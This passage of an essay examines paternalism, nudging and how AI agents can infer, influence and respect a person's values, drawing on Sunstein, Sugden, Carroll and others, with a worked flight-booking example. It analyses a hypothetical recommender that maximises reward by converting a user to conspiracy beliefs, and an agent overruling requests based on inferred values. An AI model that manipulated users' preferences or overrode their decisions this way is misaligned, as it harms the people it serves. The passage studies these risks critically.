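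Before interfering, an agent could find out whether the person is making a mistake. Dworkin retells John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. We can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he wanted to. An agent rarely needs to hold anyone back, because it can send a message. For example, it can tell a traveler that her flight lands a day later than she may expect.

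### Better off by one's own judgment

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's defence of nudging relies on people's own goals, because they want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge changes how a choice is presented, in a way that predictably affects what people do, without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan would be a terrific idea but has never got around to it. The university starts enrolling everyone automatically and lets them opt out. Edna stays in and is very glad to be enrolled. Sunstein says he and Thaler accept a mild form of paternalism, and use the test of whether people are better off, as judged by themselves, to restrict what paternalists may do. He compares a nudge to a GPS device,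 which is meant to find the best route to a destination the driver chooses.

Sugden replies that if a GPS device is paternalistic, so are a road atlas, a mechanic and a gardener, and the word is no longer useful. Dworkin's conditions for paternalism support him, because a driver who switches on the device has asked for directions. The pension plan is a better example of paternalism because nobody asked for Edna's consent.

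The test works well for Edna because she already wanted to join, but its result is unclear when the nudge changes the person's judgment. Sunstein imagines a woman called Mary whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't switch. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one and kept it too. Sunstein also imagines Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but refuses if his doctor stresses what he could lose by having it.

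Mary and Thomas would say they were better off whichever way someone had nudged them. Sunstein accepts that the test can't show which nudge is better in such cases. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out any nudge that leaves people unhappy with the result.

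Sugden doubts that Thomas's own judgment can settle how his doctor should describe the operation. Shortly before it, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on the last description he came across, so his doctor can't use it to choose between descriptions. The doctor would need to know what Thomas would prefer without any such influence, and Thomas may have no such preference. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* defends nudging but, for the same reason, looks for a standard other than people's own judgment.

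This is a serious problem for an agent that checks its inferences by later asking people whether they are satisfied. Mary's agent could infer that she values low costs, enrol her in the cheap plan, and record her contentment as proof that it was right, even though she would also have been content if it had inferred the opposite and chosen a different plan.

### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

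Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people rather than by how well they satisfy preferences. He set out this approach in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), without assuming that people's preferences are coherent. He modelled a market in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational, and found that the market still met his criterion. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he defends the view that opportunity takes priority over welfare, and even over parts of well-being such as health.

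If we apply this idea to Thomas, we can ask whether he is free to have the operation and free to refuse it, and we no longer need to know which he really prefers. An agent that removes flights with overnight layovers from the traveller's list reduces her opportunities, however much she would have regretted choosing one, while an agent that finds a flight she had overlooked adds to them.

But opportunity is little help in deciding how to arrange the options. Reordering a list of 40 flights leaves her opportunities unchanged, yet she may well book whichever flight is at the top. Opportunity is also an awkward standard for an agent, because people use agents to avoid looking through 40 flights. *Taking psychology seriously* argues from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, that Sugden's criterion is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough.

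Some people also want fewer opportunities. Sugden mentions a "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed time. The button is an extra opportunity whose purpose is to remove others. An agent could respect both the wish for opportunities and the wish for fewer by removing options only when the person asks, not when it merely infers that they would be better off.

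### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024) applies his defence of nudging to AI. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* proposes tools that use AI to help consumers who lack information or make predictable mistakes. Such people harm their future selves, and economists call these harms internalities. Sunstein wants the tools to be highly personalised and to leave people very free to choose, because different consumers care about different things.

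Suppose the traveller is buying a car. One model is $2,000 cheaper than another but will use $600 more fuel a year. Over eight years the extra fuel costs $4,800, so she would spend $2,800 more in total on the cheaper car. If she hasn't thought about fuel, a choice engine that shows her the total corrects a mistake about means. But she may have thought about it and still want the cheaper car because she enjoys driving it. The engine has to infer which of these is true before it can judge whether her choice would leave her future self worse off.

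Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome their biases. He also warns that companies could use the engines to exploit those biases. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he warns that the engines may have behavioural biases of their own. These risks are reasons to regulate choice engines, but they would not apply to an honest and accurate one.

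The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* would still object that the engine's "greatest danger is that it works". Liberals such as Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because people usually know their own situation best. If a machine knows a person's biases and gaps in knowledge better than she does, and can predict what she will want next year, that reason for leaving the choice to her no longer applies.

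Mill had another defence that does not depend on who knows best. Dworkin quotes his remark that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". On this view, a choice engine's accuracy is a good reason to consult it but no reason to let it decide. Sunstein's proposal leaves the final choice to the person, so the objection is strongest when people accept an engine's advice without examining it. They are still free to say no, but they are no longer doing much to lay out their own existence.

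### Is every question a nudge?

Sugden and Sunstein also disagree about how many people want help with self-control, and their evidence shows how hard it is to ask without influencing the answer. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online. He first told them that many people believe they have an issue of self-control, gave examples such as eating or drinking too much, and then asked whether they had any such issue. About 70% said they did. Sugden calls the opening words "a classic nudge in itself", because people tend to go along with what they hear others think.

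Sugden prefers to look at what people do. He cites a news report that about 3,000 accounts a week used the panic button at a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, or roughly one in 900. But if different people used it each week, the total would be nearly 6% in a year. Neither figure shows how many people want help with self-control, because plenty of people who want help with drinking or saving don't gamble.

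Any question that predictably affects answers without removing options fits Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge. For example, people asked to price two bets favour the long shot more than people asked to choose between them, though both bets remain available. A question that forces people to choose between killing men and killing women is worse than a nudge, because it removes the answer most of them want.

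No format for asking people about their values is neutral. An agent that wants to know how the traveller feels about layovers has to choose a kind of question, such as asking her to pick an option or name a price, and it has to mention either the money or the waiting first. Thaler and Sunstein make the same point about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. But the fact that designers will influence people anyway does not justify using whichever format suits them.

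We can accept that some influence is unavoidable and still object to a particular influence that someone could have avoided. A cafeteria must put something at eye level, but that does not justify putting there whatever the supplier has paid to promote. Similarly, the agent's designers could vary the order of the questions, or ask in two ways and compare the answers. The questions would still influence the answers, but they would no longer push every answer in one direction.

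Designers could also tell people what they are doing. Dworkin distinguishes several things that people might know about a nudge. Students in a cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level, but they may not know that someone put it there to make them eat better, or that this works because people tend to take what is in front of them. In a study of decisions about end-of-life care, telling people that the researchers had chosen a default because defaults usually work did not reduce its effect. So designers lose little by being open, but knowing about an influence doesn't by itself protect people from it.

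Dworkin considers a more demanding test, under which a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she learned of it, and it would then stop working on her. The traveller probably wouldn't mind learning that the agent asks about time first because people often forget it, but she would mind learning that it asks about comfort first because people then buy more expensive tickets.

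The effects of a question also last longer than those of most nudges. When a student takes an apple because it was at eye level, the effect may be over by the afternoon, but if the way the agent asks leads the traveller to name a high price for avoiding a layover, the agent may spend her money accordingly for years. This is a reason to hold questions to a higher standard than cafeteria layouts, even when each question seems trivial.

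### Changing the answers to suit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to influence people's answers. Every algorithm that learns from comparisons assumes something about how people compare things. Researchers usually try to make that assumption match how people answer, but this team tried to get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes they do.

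The participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle in a simple game. Suppose the vehicle loses a point for each square it moves, gains a point for a coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination, which is ten squares away. In one clip, it drives three squares in the wrong direction and collects a coin. In the other, it drives three squares towards the destination.

| | Points so far | Best possible final score |
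|---|---|---|
| Drives away and collects a coin | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 − 13 + 50 = 35 |
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 |

Someone who judges by points so far will favour the coin, while someone who judges by the quality of the decisions will favour the direct route, because the detour loses five points. With these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the first person would choose the coin 73% of the time and the second would choose the direct route 99% of the time. Most algorithms treat people's answers as judgements of points so far. Given the answers of someone who judges by decisions, such an algorithm might infer that she dislikes coins.

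The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one of these methods. All participants first learned how the game awarded points.

| Intervention | Participants | Effect on their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Show the points so far, or the points lost through poor decisions, beside each clip | 39 and 43, compared with 42 who saw neither | Clear shift towards whichever number people saw |
| Teach people to work out one of these numbers and use it | 10 in each group | Clear shift towards the method taught |
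| Replace "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making" | 9 in each group | Small shift towards points so far; no reliable shift towards decisions |

The numbers in the first intervention came from the game's own scoring rule, which designers would not have when learning what somebody wants. The other two interventions could work in practice, although training may not carry over from one game to another. When participants judged clips from a new game, those trained to count points still did so, but training in judging decisions had no reliable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this was because the participants were tired.

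In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers changed the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path left the vehicle, but the only reliable shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

In most of the comparisons, the algorithm more often learned a goal that produced nearly perfect play when it was given the altered answers. But training people to count points in the original game made the learned goals worse.

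Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their approach by saying it leaves people's underlying values alone and changes only how people turn those values into answers. This is plausible in their experiments, because the values were the game's points and the researchers had taught everyone the same ones. But for the same reason, the experiments can't show that the defence holds elsewhere. If the traveller has no settled view about long layovers, a question about "immediate outcomes" may lead her to form one that gives little weight to how she will feel the next day.

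The interventions also differ in how easy they are to justify. People can honestly answer a clear question about which path has the better immediate outcome, and an algorithm will model them more accurately than before if it treats the answer as a judgment about immediate outcomes, not as an overall preference. Training someone to decide by a formula influences her more, since she may start to use the formula in her own life. The researchers say that designers may want people to follow a particular model because it makes the algorithm simpler or needs less data. That could be a good reason to ask for her help with a task, but it doesn't give her a reason to change how she thinks about what she wants.

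### When the agent changes what people want

People may use an agent for years, unlike a questionnaire, and it can keep influencing them throughout. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system wrongly treats a person's preferences as fixed. Most systems try to maximise the sum of R(action) over time, where R scores how much the person likes each action. Carroll and colleagues replace R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so its designers have to decide which θ to use when scoring them.

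In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He doesn't want to see them, and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each one after that at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen gets a higher total by showing him three theories than by doing nothing. It would therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

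Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a problem with each:

| Whose judgment the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Bob's early objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
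| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone do better than that |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | The system may offer clickbait, which pleases people briefly and then disappoints them |
| That of one version of the person, treated as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
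| That of every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

The test that people should be better off "as judged by themselves" has the same problem. A nudge can change people's judgment, so the result can depend on whether we ask them before or after it. Mary and Bob both approve afterwards, but in both cases the system that seeks their approval helped produce it.

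Relying on the starting judgment doesn't prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet, and will keep encouraging him even though he will then hate being one.

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π, which is a plan for what the system does in every situation, is acceptable only if

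expected score of π under R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ the person could reach

The system must choose a policy that passes, and no other passing policy may be better for some versions of the person and worse for none. Like Bernheim and Rangel's method for inconsistent choices, this approach acts only where a person's otherwise conflicting judgments agree. It would leave Bob alone because his present self objects. But it would also leave alone someone whose only objection to a treatment came from a delusion the treatment would cure.

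The mathematics doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose a man hates his first run, scoring it at −100, but comes to love running and scores every later run at +100. Bob's scores are the same, yet many people would be glad that a friend had talked the man into running. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts the model leaves out, such as whether the influence was legitimate.

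The researchers' examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that these failures can happen but not that they are common. The model also requires "doing nothing" to have a clear meaning, which is doubtful when somebody already relies on the agent. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

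### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the claims that people have several layers of preferences, from passing urges to lasting values, that these preferences change, and that people form them through interaction. They think that no system can avoid influencing people altogether, and that requiring every version of a person to agree would too often leave the system doing nothing. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes the person.

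One limit concerns conflict between the layers. A system should not satisfy someone's urges in a way that keeps undermining their values. It should also leave people able to endorse what happened when they look back, and should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. The most distinctive limit is a budget for influence:

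Σ d(preferences with the system, preferences without it) ≤ B

Here d is the distance between the two sets of preferences at each point in time, and B is the maximum total distance the designers allow. Designers can replace "without it" with another comparison, such as what a student would have come to care about with a human tutor.

Suppose the traveller would have kept valuing an hour of waiting at $28 without the agent, but after a month with it she values the hour at $30 from then on. The distance is $2 in every later month, so it uses up $24 of the budget in a year, although her preference changed only once. Counting the change every month makes sense if lasting influence matters more than temporary influence, but even a small lasting change will then exceed any fixed budget if the counting continues long enough.

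Kanwal and Tran add a maximum for d at each moment, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change. As written, the maximum limits how far a person may end up from where they would have been, so a $2 change overnight and a $2 change over a year would both pass or both fail. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month's distance with the previous month's.

The budget helps with the problem of manufactured approval. Kanwal and Tran's rule about looking back uses the person's final preferences, so on its own it would approve of what happened to Bob. With a small enough budget, the system couldn't have changed him that much. The budget protects someone like Mary less, because it takes very little to make her content with either health plan.

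A budget can also protect harmful preferences. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own works poorly for addiction, because the preferences they would have developed may be the problem. They present their formulas as a sketch and leave others to choose the budget, the comparison and the measure of distance. Each choice involves a judgment about which changes in a person are acceptable, so the designers still make decisions on the person's behalf.

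They also argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. An agent that books two flights a year will hardly change what the traveller wants from life, so auditing her tastes because of it would be absurd. If it also chose her news and talked to her every evening, her approval would be much weaker evidence that it was serving her well.

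## How can a person keep authority over values inferred for them?

If an agent influences what the traveller wants, her approval doesn't prove that it has understood her. The agent can still leave the decisions to her, provided she has a real chance to shape its inferences, reject them and change her mind later. This takes her time, and giving her a say doesn't always make the inferences more accurate.

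### Building values in the open

Decision analysts, who help people think through complicated choices, worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Gregory and colleagues wanted survey designers to act as architects of people's values, and they proposed a method. Suppose a factory pollutes Lake Michigan and a court needs to put a dollar value on the damage. An ordinary survey would describe the damage and ask people what they would pay to prevent it. Gregory and colleagues would first ask groups of affected people what they care about, such as beautiful beaches, fishing jobs and genetic diversity. An analyst would tie each concern to something measurable, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach. Scientists would supply the facts, so people could say what matters to them without having to understand the chemistry.

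People would then score each kind of damage from 0 to 100 and say how much each kind matters compared with the others. The analyst would check these comparisons against one another. If someone says that the beaches matter twice as much as the jobs, and the jobs four times as much as genetic diversity, the analyst would ask whether the beaches matter eight times as much as genetic diversity. The analyst would convert the comparisons into money only at the end. If the lost jobs cost $2 million and the damage to the beaches counts twice as much, the damage to the beaches comes to $4 million.

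An experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff shows why it helps to leave money until last. People judged how serious various causes of death were for society by comparing each with a standard loss, which was $1 million for some people and $10,000 for others. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times their standard, and the second group rated it at 0.89 times theirs. Taken literally, these ratings imply losses of $910,000 and $8,900. People ranked the causes of death consistently, but their answers were almost useless as prices. An agent might likewise learn more by asking the traveller whether sleep matters more to her than arriving early than by asking her to put a price on each.

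The procedure gives affected people more authority than an ordinary survey does, because they decide which concerns count. It also leaves a record of how their answers led to the total, which anyone can challenge. Gregory and colleagues expect the procedure to affect the values people express in ways nobody can predict exactly, and they don't claim it is neutral.

It is also slow, because a trained analyst has to stay with each group throughout. Gregory and colleagues suggest three to ten groups of three to seven people, so a few dozen people would represent a population, whereas an ordinary survey might question thousands. If the groups reach different totals, the analyst may ask whether they could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer. This could reveal that a disagreement mattered to no one, but it could also pressure people into agreeing. In 1992, Gregory and colleagues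 knew of nobody who had used the method to value environmental damage.

Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe a trial of a similar method in energy policy in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*. In two "public value forums", West German citizens combined group discussion with this kind of scoring. The participants' intuitive judgments conflicted substantially with the results calculated from their scores. They were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so, moving towards more moderate policies. They may have become more moderate because they had thought harder, or because it is uncomfortable to hold an extreme position in a group. But they made the changes themselves, so the forums are better evidence that people can stay in charge of such a process than that it produces accurate results. The forums were expensive and time-consuming, so Keeney and colleagues mainly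 recommended them for small groups of opinion leaders and representatives.

### A conversation that becomes a reward model

A language model can do some of the analyst's work much more cheaply. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that discusses a value with someone and then uses the conversation to judge new cases. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo explained what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple computer game. Four characters each own an orchard, and a blue one earns points by picking apples. The conversation works like this:

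1. The system sorts clips of the game into groups of similar ones and shows a typical clip from each. The person says whether the blue character was respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests others. The person says whether these matter, and can go back to the clips if they have changed their mind.
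3. The system finds the clip it is least sure about and asks the person to judge it.
4. To judge a new clip, the model reads the whole conversation and predicts what the person would say.

In step 3, the system measures its uncertainty about a clip as

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

This is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers both answers equally likely.

After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 clips, and the researchers tested the model on 20 it had not seen. They compared it with a version that skipped the reflection in step 2. They also trained small neural networks on 30 of each person's labels. In a second study, nine people did the same with accidents from the Moral Machine.

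| Accuracy | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Same system without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50% on respect, because the researchers gave equal weight to the clips each person considered respectful and those they considered disrespectful. Reflection helped in both studies, although nine people is a very small sample. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an old model, so the comparisons are more informative than the percentages.

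The conversations took about 16 minutes for respect and 18 for cars. At the speed participants worked, labelling 30 cases would take about seven or eight minutes. For cars, plain labels produced a much more accurate model in less than half the time. The conversation was most useful for respect, where participants had very different ideas. They relied on 12 different features between them, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

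The improvement from reflection may have come from helping people express a view they already held or from giving them a new one. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Because they labelled the clips after the conversation, a suggestion that changed someone's definition would also have changed their labels, giving an advantage to the model that received the suggestion. Researchers could investigate this by having people label some clips before the conversation and again a week later.

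Participants could reject any of the system's guesses, which gave them more say than someone who only labels clips. But they never saw or approved the finished model, which applied their words to new cases in ways they could not inspect. Blair and colleagues propose testing the method with more varied people and on the behaviour of language models. They also suggest having the language model write each person's reward function as computer code, which would take less computation to run but be less flexible. People could at least check the code, though most would need it translated into plain words.

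### Asking which value is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman wanted to give a large group a say in how a chatbot behaves. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they describe a trial with 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

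If someone answers with a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer tries to find the value behind it. It might ask what they pay attention to when they make such a choice, when they last lived by this value, or whom they admire for living by it. It writes the answers on a "values card", which the participant can edit until satisfied. A card might describe helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

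Participants then compared values. The researchers consider one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with something else. For example, the traveller may have used to book every trip by the rule "never waste money". If she now asks whether spending more would give her better time with her family, she may no longer need the old rule when visiting her sister, but still need it for other trips.

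To collect these judgments, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether each person had become wiser. When most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. If some people judge value B wiser than value A, and others judge value C wiser than B, then C gains from both judgments.

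The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the project, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. These results suggest people accepted the procedure. But the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving some participants the same story in reverse. If most people approved of the change in both directions, the arrows would depend more on how GPT-4 told the stories than on anyone's values.

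The participants also approved only the graph, and might dislike the answers of a chatbot trained on it. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, generating artificial training data for an openly available model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* is a small language model trained on artificial conversations that involve values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to markets, regulation and negotiations between AI agents, but describes such work as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

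A moral graph gives authority to a group, which makes sense for a chatbot that talks to millions of people but suits a personal agent less well. If most people thought it wiser to put family before money, an agent that followed their graph could spend the traveller's savings on a value she doesn't share. She could instead use the same method to compare only her own cards, saying which should come first on which kind of trip.

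### Letting people edit the result

Edelman and colleagues want agents to represent values in a form that people can inspect and contest. For example, if a user says they want to live healthily, the agent might check whether they care about enjoying physical activity or about improving their test results.

Medicine could use a similar check before a patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor trained on someone's records could draft their advance directive. The person would then approve or edit the draft, with their family's help if they wanted it. Milian and Bhattacharyya have suggested a similar way to prepare a living will. The predictor is unfinished, so both ideas remain proposals.

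A patient who signed the draft while she was well would turn a prediction into her own decision. She might also find situations in it that she would not have thought of. But a draft she never signed is still a prediction, and hospitals would have to keep it separate from her directive.

The main worry is that people will accept whatever an agent shows them. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they accepted. They are criticizing systems that store values as ordinary text, but the criticism also applies to values cards, because GPT-4 drafts them in conversation. The card format may filter out slogans, but not plausible values that the person doesn't hold.

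The evidence is mixed on whether people simply go along with values suggested to them. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often don't challenge false records of their own choices, and many Moral Machine players left sliders where the computer had put them. But the students in Bond and colleagues' study gave an invented objective a low rating, and some of Blair and colleagues' participants kept their original definition of respect despite the system's suggestions. The moral graph's high approval rates could result from either accurate cards or compliant participants, so they don't settle the question.

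How much an approval tells the agent depends on how often the person approves things that are false. Suppose 80% of the lines in the traveller's profile are true and she approves 95% of the true ones. If she approves a share *f* of the false ones, the probability that an approved line is true is

P(true, given approval) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × f)

| Share of false lines she approves | Probability that an approved line is true |
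|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% |

If she approves 90% of the false lines, her approval barely raises the chance that a line is true above the initial 80%. The agent could estimate *f*, the share of false lines she approves, by adding a few lines that contradict what she has plainly told it, such as "always checks two suitcases" for someone who travels with hand luggage, and counting how many she approves. She should agree to this test in advance, and the agent should delete any of the added lines she misses.

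The agent could also ask the person to do more before it treats a value as approved. She could write her own list before seeing the agent's, choose between two opposite descriptions of herself, or give an example of a time when she acted on the value. Doing this for fifty values would take hours, so the agent should save it for those that could lead to expensive or irreversible decisions.

### Following the standards of a role

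Tan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should rely less on a model of the person's preferences and more on the standards of a good assistant, much as a travel agent can behave professionally towards a client she has just met. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume what someone wants, or that a preference in one context holds in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without presenting one as the best. It leaves people free to change their values and doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to help someone harm others.

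Such standards can protect the traveller's authority even when the agent knows little about her. If she is torn between Kyoto and Tasmania, an agent that maximises a score has to decide which trip is better. An agent that follows these standards would explain how the trips differ and let her choose, without first needing to infer that she likes to make such decisions herself.

The role still requires a lot of inference. Tan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, which they distinguish from learning how to assist. They even consider a single score reasonable for narrow tasks such as travel planning, because people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. The assistant would therefore estimate what the traveller would pay to avoid a layover, but the standards of its role would limit how it could use the estimate.

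One of the proposed standards, described by Tan and colleagues, is that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. This needs more inference than following requests does, because an agent has to infer the person's values and decide when a request conflicts with them. That could lead the agent to overrule the person. The standards would need to make clear that the agent may raise the conflict but must accept the person's answer when the decision is theirs to make.

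Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. This would give the public a say over how assistants behave, but would not by itself give the traveller a say over her own assistant. She might find constant requests for confirmation annoying, so the standards could let her waive some protections, such as approving every booking, but not others, such as the agent telling her about commissions.

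The case for role-based standards is mostly philosophical so far. Tan and colleagues argue that AI companies already come close to using them when they ask annotators whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it. They suggest training assistants on people's judgments of what good assistance is. Experiments would need to test whether an assistant trained this way asks for permission at the right times.

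### Booking the flight

Parts of these procedures can work together. Suppose the traveller is flying to her sister's wedding and can choose between a $1,500 ticket with a four-hour layover and a $1,590 ticket without it.

| Step | Does it protect accuracy? | Does it protect authority? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lists what matters before seeing any flights | Yes | Partly, because she sets the topics | A few minutes |
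| The agent asks about the layover in two formats | Yes | No | An extra question |
| It asks again if her answers disagree | Yes, if one was a mistake | Yes, because she settles the conflict | Another message, which may influence her |
| It limits spending until she confirms | No, but it limits the damage from errors | Yes | Missed fares |
| She can withdraw permission | Yes, if her views have changed | Yes | Some purchases are final |

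Experiments on forgetting and question formats support the steps that ask her questions. The spending limit and the right to withdraw rest mainly on the argument that the journey is hers to decide.

The agent first asks what matters to her about this trip and warns her that most people leave out half of what matters to them. She mentions the price and the date, then adds that she wants to arrive rested. The agent shows her the two tickets, and she picks the one for $1,590. It also asks for the most she would pay to avoid a four-hour layover, and she says $75. It asks her both to choose a ticket and to name a price because people are poor judges of which kind of answer represents them better.

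Her choice implies that avoiding the layover is worth at least $90, so her answers conflict. The agent shows her both answers, without recommending either, and asks whether one is a mistake. She might say she forgot she would have to buy dinner at the airport, and raise her price to $100. Or she might stand by both answers, in which case she has no exact price for the agent to find. The agent should then record that she would pay $75 and is undecided about larger amounts, and ask which ticket to buy. She chooses the one for $1,590.

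She also gives the agent permission to spend up to $75 to avoid a four-hour layover on later trips. It has to ask her about anything else. A month later, it finds a ticket for $1,300 with a 20-hour layover and one for $1,600 without a layover. If she would pay $75 to avoid four hours, she might pay $375 to avoid 20, or only $168, depending on how much she minds each additional hour. The agent therefore can't tell whether she would pay the extra $300. It may use its best guess to recommend a ticket, but it doesn't have permission to buy one.

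Waiting for her answer can be expensive. Suppose the fare rises by $100 in one case out of ten while the agent waits, so waiting costs an average of $10 per booking. If the agent would otherwise buy the wrong ticket one time in twenty, at a cost to her of $400, asking saves $20 on average, which is more than waiting costs. If a better agent made this mistake only one time in a hundred, asking would save just $4, and she would be better off financially if the agent bought the ticket without asking. It is still up to her whether to let it. She could say, "If I don't reply within six hours, buy the one you recommend, as long as it's no more than $300 extra."

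Her confirmation should apply only to that ticket unless she says otherwise, because she may want to avoid a 20-hour layover before a wedding but not mind one on holiday.

She can lower the limit or cancel any permission at any time, without giving a reason. The agent then follows the new rule for future bookings, shows her what it bought under the old one, and cancels any refundable tickets she no longer wants. It can't recover the money for a nonrefundable ticket, so it should be strictest about getting her confirmation before a purchase it can't undo.

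Withdrawing permission to act on an inference also leaves open whether the agent should remember it. If she stops the agent from paying to avoid layovers because she has lost her job, she may still want it to know that she dislikes waiting, so that it can choose between flights at the same price. But if she stops it because she resents having a machine draw conclusions about her, she will probably want it to delete the inference too. The agent should ask her which she wants.
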